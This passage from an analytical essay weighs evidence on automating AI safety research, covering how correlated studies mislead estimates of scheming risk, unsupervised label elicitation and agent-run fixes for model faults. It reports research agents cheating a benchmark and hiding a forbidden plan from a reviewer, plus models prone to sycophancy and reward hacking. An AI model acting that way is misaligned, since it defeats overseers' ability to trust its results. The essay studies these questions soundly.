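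A scheming agent therefore passes one test with probability $0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.9=0.36$. An innocent one passes with probability 0.9, so a single clean result divides the odds of scheming by 2.5. If every paper relied on a separate theory, ten clean results would divide the odds by $2.5^{10}$, or about 9,500. But if all of them rely on one theory, $n$ clean results divide the odds by

$$\frac{0.9^n}{0.9\times0.3^n+0.1\times0.9^n},$$

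which never exceeds 10.

| Clean papers | Chance of scheming, separate theories | Chance of scheming, one shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

A reader who treated ten papers that share a theory as independent would understate the risk by a factor of about 900. Ninety more papers based on that theory would make the reader more overconfident without making the agent any safer. Splitting the ten papers evenly between two unrelated theories would lower the true risk to about 0.3%, far lower than any number of papers based on one theory could.

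The floor of 2.4% comes almost entirely from the 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and nothing in the ten papers measures that chance. If it were 1%, the floor would be about 0.25%. Checking the theory against an independent source would therefore be more useful than another paper that assumes it. The shared assumption may be hard to find, though, because papers seldom state what everyone in a field believes.

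### Can a model's labels outgrow its teachers?

Supporters of unsupervised elicitation reasonably reply that a method that uses no human labels works the same way whether or not people know the answer. Nothing obvious changes when questions become too hard for people, so success on questions people can check is some evidence about those they can't. Jiaxin Wen, who led the work on internal coherence maximization, wrote in an online discussion that such methods definitely have the potential to go beyond human ability. He also distinguished eliciting what a model knows from the separate problem of overseeing it.

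The blog-post experiment is good evidence that a model's own labels do not always reproduce human judgement. People scored 60%, so a model that reproduced their judgement should have scored about the same, but the model's labels reached nearly 80%.

The model probably followed the author's actual sex rather than people's guesses because blogs often reveal who wrote them, so the training text presumably contained many more examples of how men and women write than of people guessing an author's sex. Shrivastava and colleagues also got about 75% from the model with a plain question, where the original experiment had reported about 65%, so elicitation had little left to add. In the PolitiFact statements, by contrast, opinion is the more prominent pattern. On a question such as whether a new kind of AI system would deceive its makers, a model can read plenty of opinion but almost no record of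 outcomes. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to reveal superhuman knowledge where a prominent and consistent human belief is wrong.

Wen also suggested training agents on tasks that are too hard for people but whose answers eventually become known, such as predicting research results. This would provide gold labels for tasks beyond human ability, which the loop lacks. But it would teach a model to predict what an experiment will find, and assessing safety also requires deciding what the finding means. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about a similar proposal, arguing that a model trained to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests can learn no more about honesty than those tests measure.

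### What automated researchers have achieved

Other evidence comes from agents that already do safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that their agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults of small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, applied each one for about half an hour on one processor and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The agents could not see the benchmark questions,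 and a further benchmark did not count towards the score.

The best-scoring methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced nearly all the faults in open-ended conversations designed to provoke them, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and on these the agents took 6.4 hours on average to find a method better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a fair comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

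About 74% of the methods used text that the target model had generated, and nearly all the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Self-generated data can therefore weaken a fault that agreement checks sometimes strengthen. It did so here because the methods were selected using external benchmarks rather than the model's agreement with itself.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a test covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. A weaker model can thus help train a stronger one, at least on faults that a test can measure.

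The study also partly supports the pessimists. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, as one would expect if they had exploited a weakness specific to that benchmark. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in a few it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. But the suspected cases were confirmed by Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that was under suspicion. Any cheating it doesn't recognise would be missing from the count, so the 2.4% rate is better read as a minimum.

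Chen and colleagues cite and accept Bowkis's argument. They chose faults that already had benchmarks, partly so that a fixed test rather than someone's impression could decide whether a method worked. Their success shows that automated safety research can work where good measurements exist, but not whether it can work without them.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, agrees that conceptual research is harder to evaluate, since the main check is for people to think about it. But he argues that agents which are good at measurable work could test and improve the methods for evaluating the rest, including scalable oversight and tools for detecting scheming. This seems the most promising reply, because it doesn't rely on agreement as a proxy for truth. It does need test cases in which researchers know the answer and the agents don't, and those cases have to resemble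 the judgements that people can't check.

### Are good values the consistent ones?

A more optimistic possibility is that consistency favours good behaviour. Bad behaviour in current models often looks like a collection of tricks, each learned in a particular situation. If a model flatters in one conversation and cheats in another for unrelated reasons, its bad answers won't predict one another well. Honest answers might, because they all follow from the same facts. A search for mutually predictable labels would then select good behaviour over bad.

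Some results are consistent with the idea that self-generated labels can supervise judgements people cannot check. The unsupervised Claude assistant scored higher on safety than the one trained on human labels. In the models with planted faults, training on self-generated labels usually weakened reward hacking, which took many forms.

Sycophancy rose on average in those models, mostly in one of them. It is a difficult case for the optimists because "agree with the user" is a simpler rule than "tell the truth" and requires no knowledge of the world. A judge that followed it would rarely contradict itself. The model that marked every liberal answer correct was also consistent, and one that marked every conservative answer correct would have been equally consistent. Checking for consistency can expose contradictory labels, but it gives no basis for choosing between two consistent sets of values.

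A model also can't work out values that are particular to someone by making its own labels agree. The poems about the sun are a trivial example, but the same is true of an organisation's rules about privacy or a patient's wishes about treatment. The researchers who developed internal coherence maximization expect people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended, so the method still needs human judgement at the hardest point.

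The hope therefore depends on which values a model has already learned. If its training text and earlier training have made honesty the most natural way to sort answers, elicitation will strengthen honesty. The assistant experiment suggests that this is often true of ordinary conversations, but it is much weaker evidence about cases where the pleasing answer differs from the true one and the reader can't tell which is which.

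### The premise in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wen and colleagues turned to unsupervised methods because they, too, consider human supervision unreliable on hard tasks. Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusions to faults that someone can measure. Neither side argues that ten papers sharing an assumption count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

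They differ over whether good performance on judgements that people can check is enough evidence of good performance on those they can't. If it is, the other premises are much weaker. Flawed reviewers would matter less because agents could learn from reliable tasks instead, and researchers could measure how correlated the agents' errors were before relying on the agents. Otherwise, a loop could pass every available test and still fail on the judgements it was built for.

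The evidence is mixed. Skill carried over to the blog posts, and training against several benchmarks carried over to an unseen one. But labels for comparing numbers didn't reliably carry over to political facts, and training against one benchmark didn't carry over to the others. In each case, researchers could tell whether the training had carried over only because they had gold labels for the harder task or another independent test of the fault.

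The claim that there is no safe chance to learn from failure is also open to challenge. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, and people can learn from each case caught with little harm done. Their argument holds only if these chances to learn end before the danger becomes serious, either because more capable systems fail in new ways or because the remaining errors are those that reviewers miss. This may well happen, but so far it is a forecast. A model's agreement can't settle whether the forecast is right, because the model learned from the same text as the forecasters.
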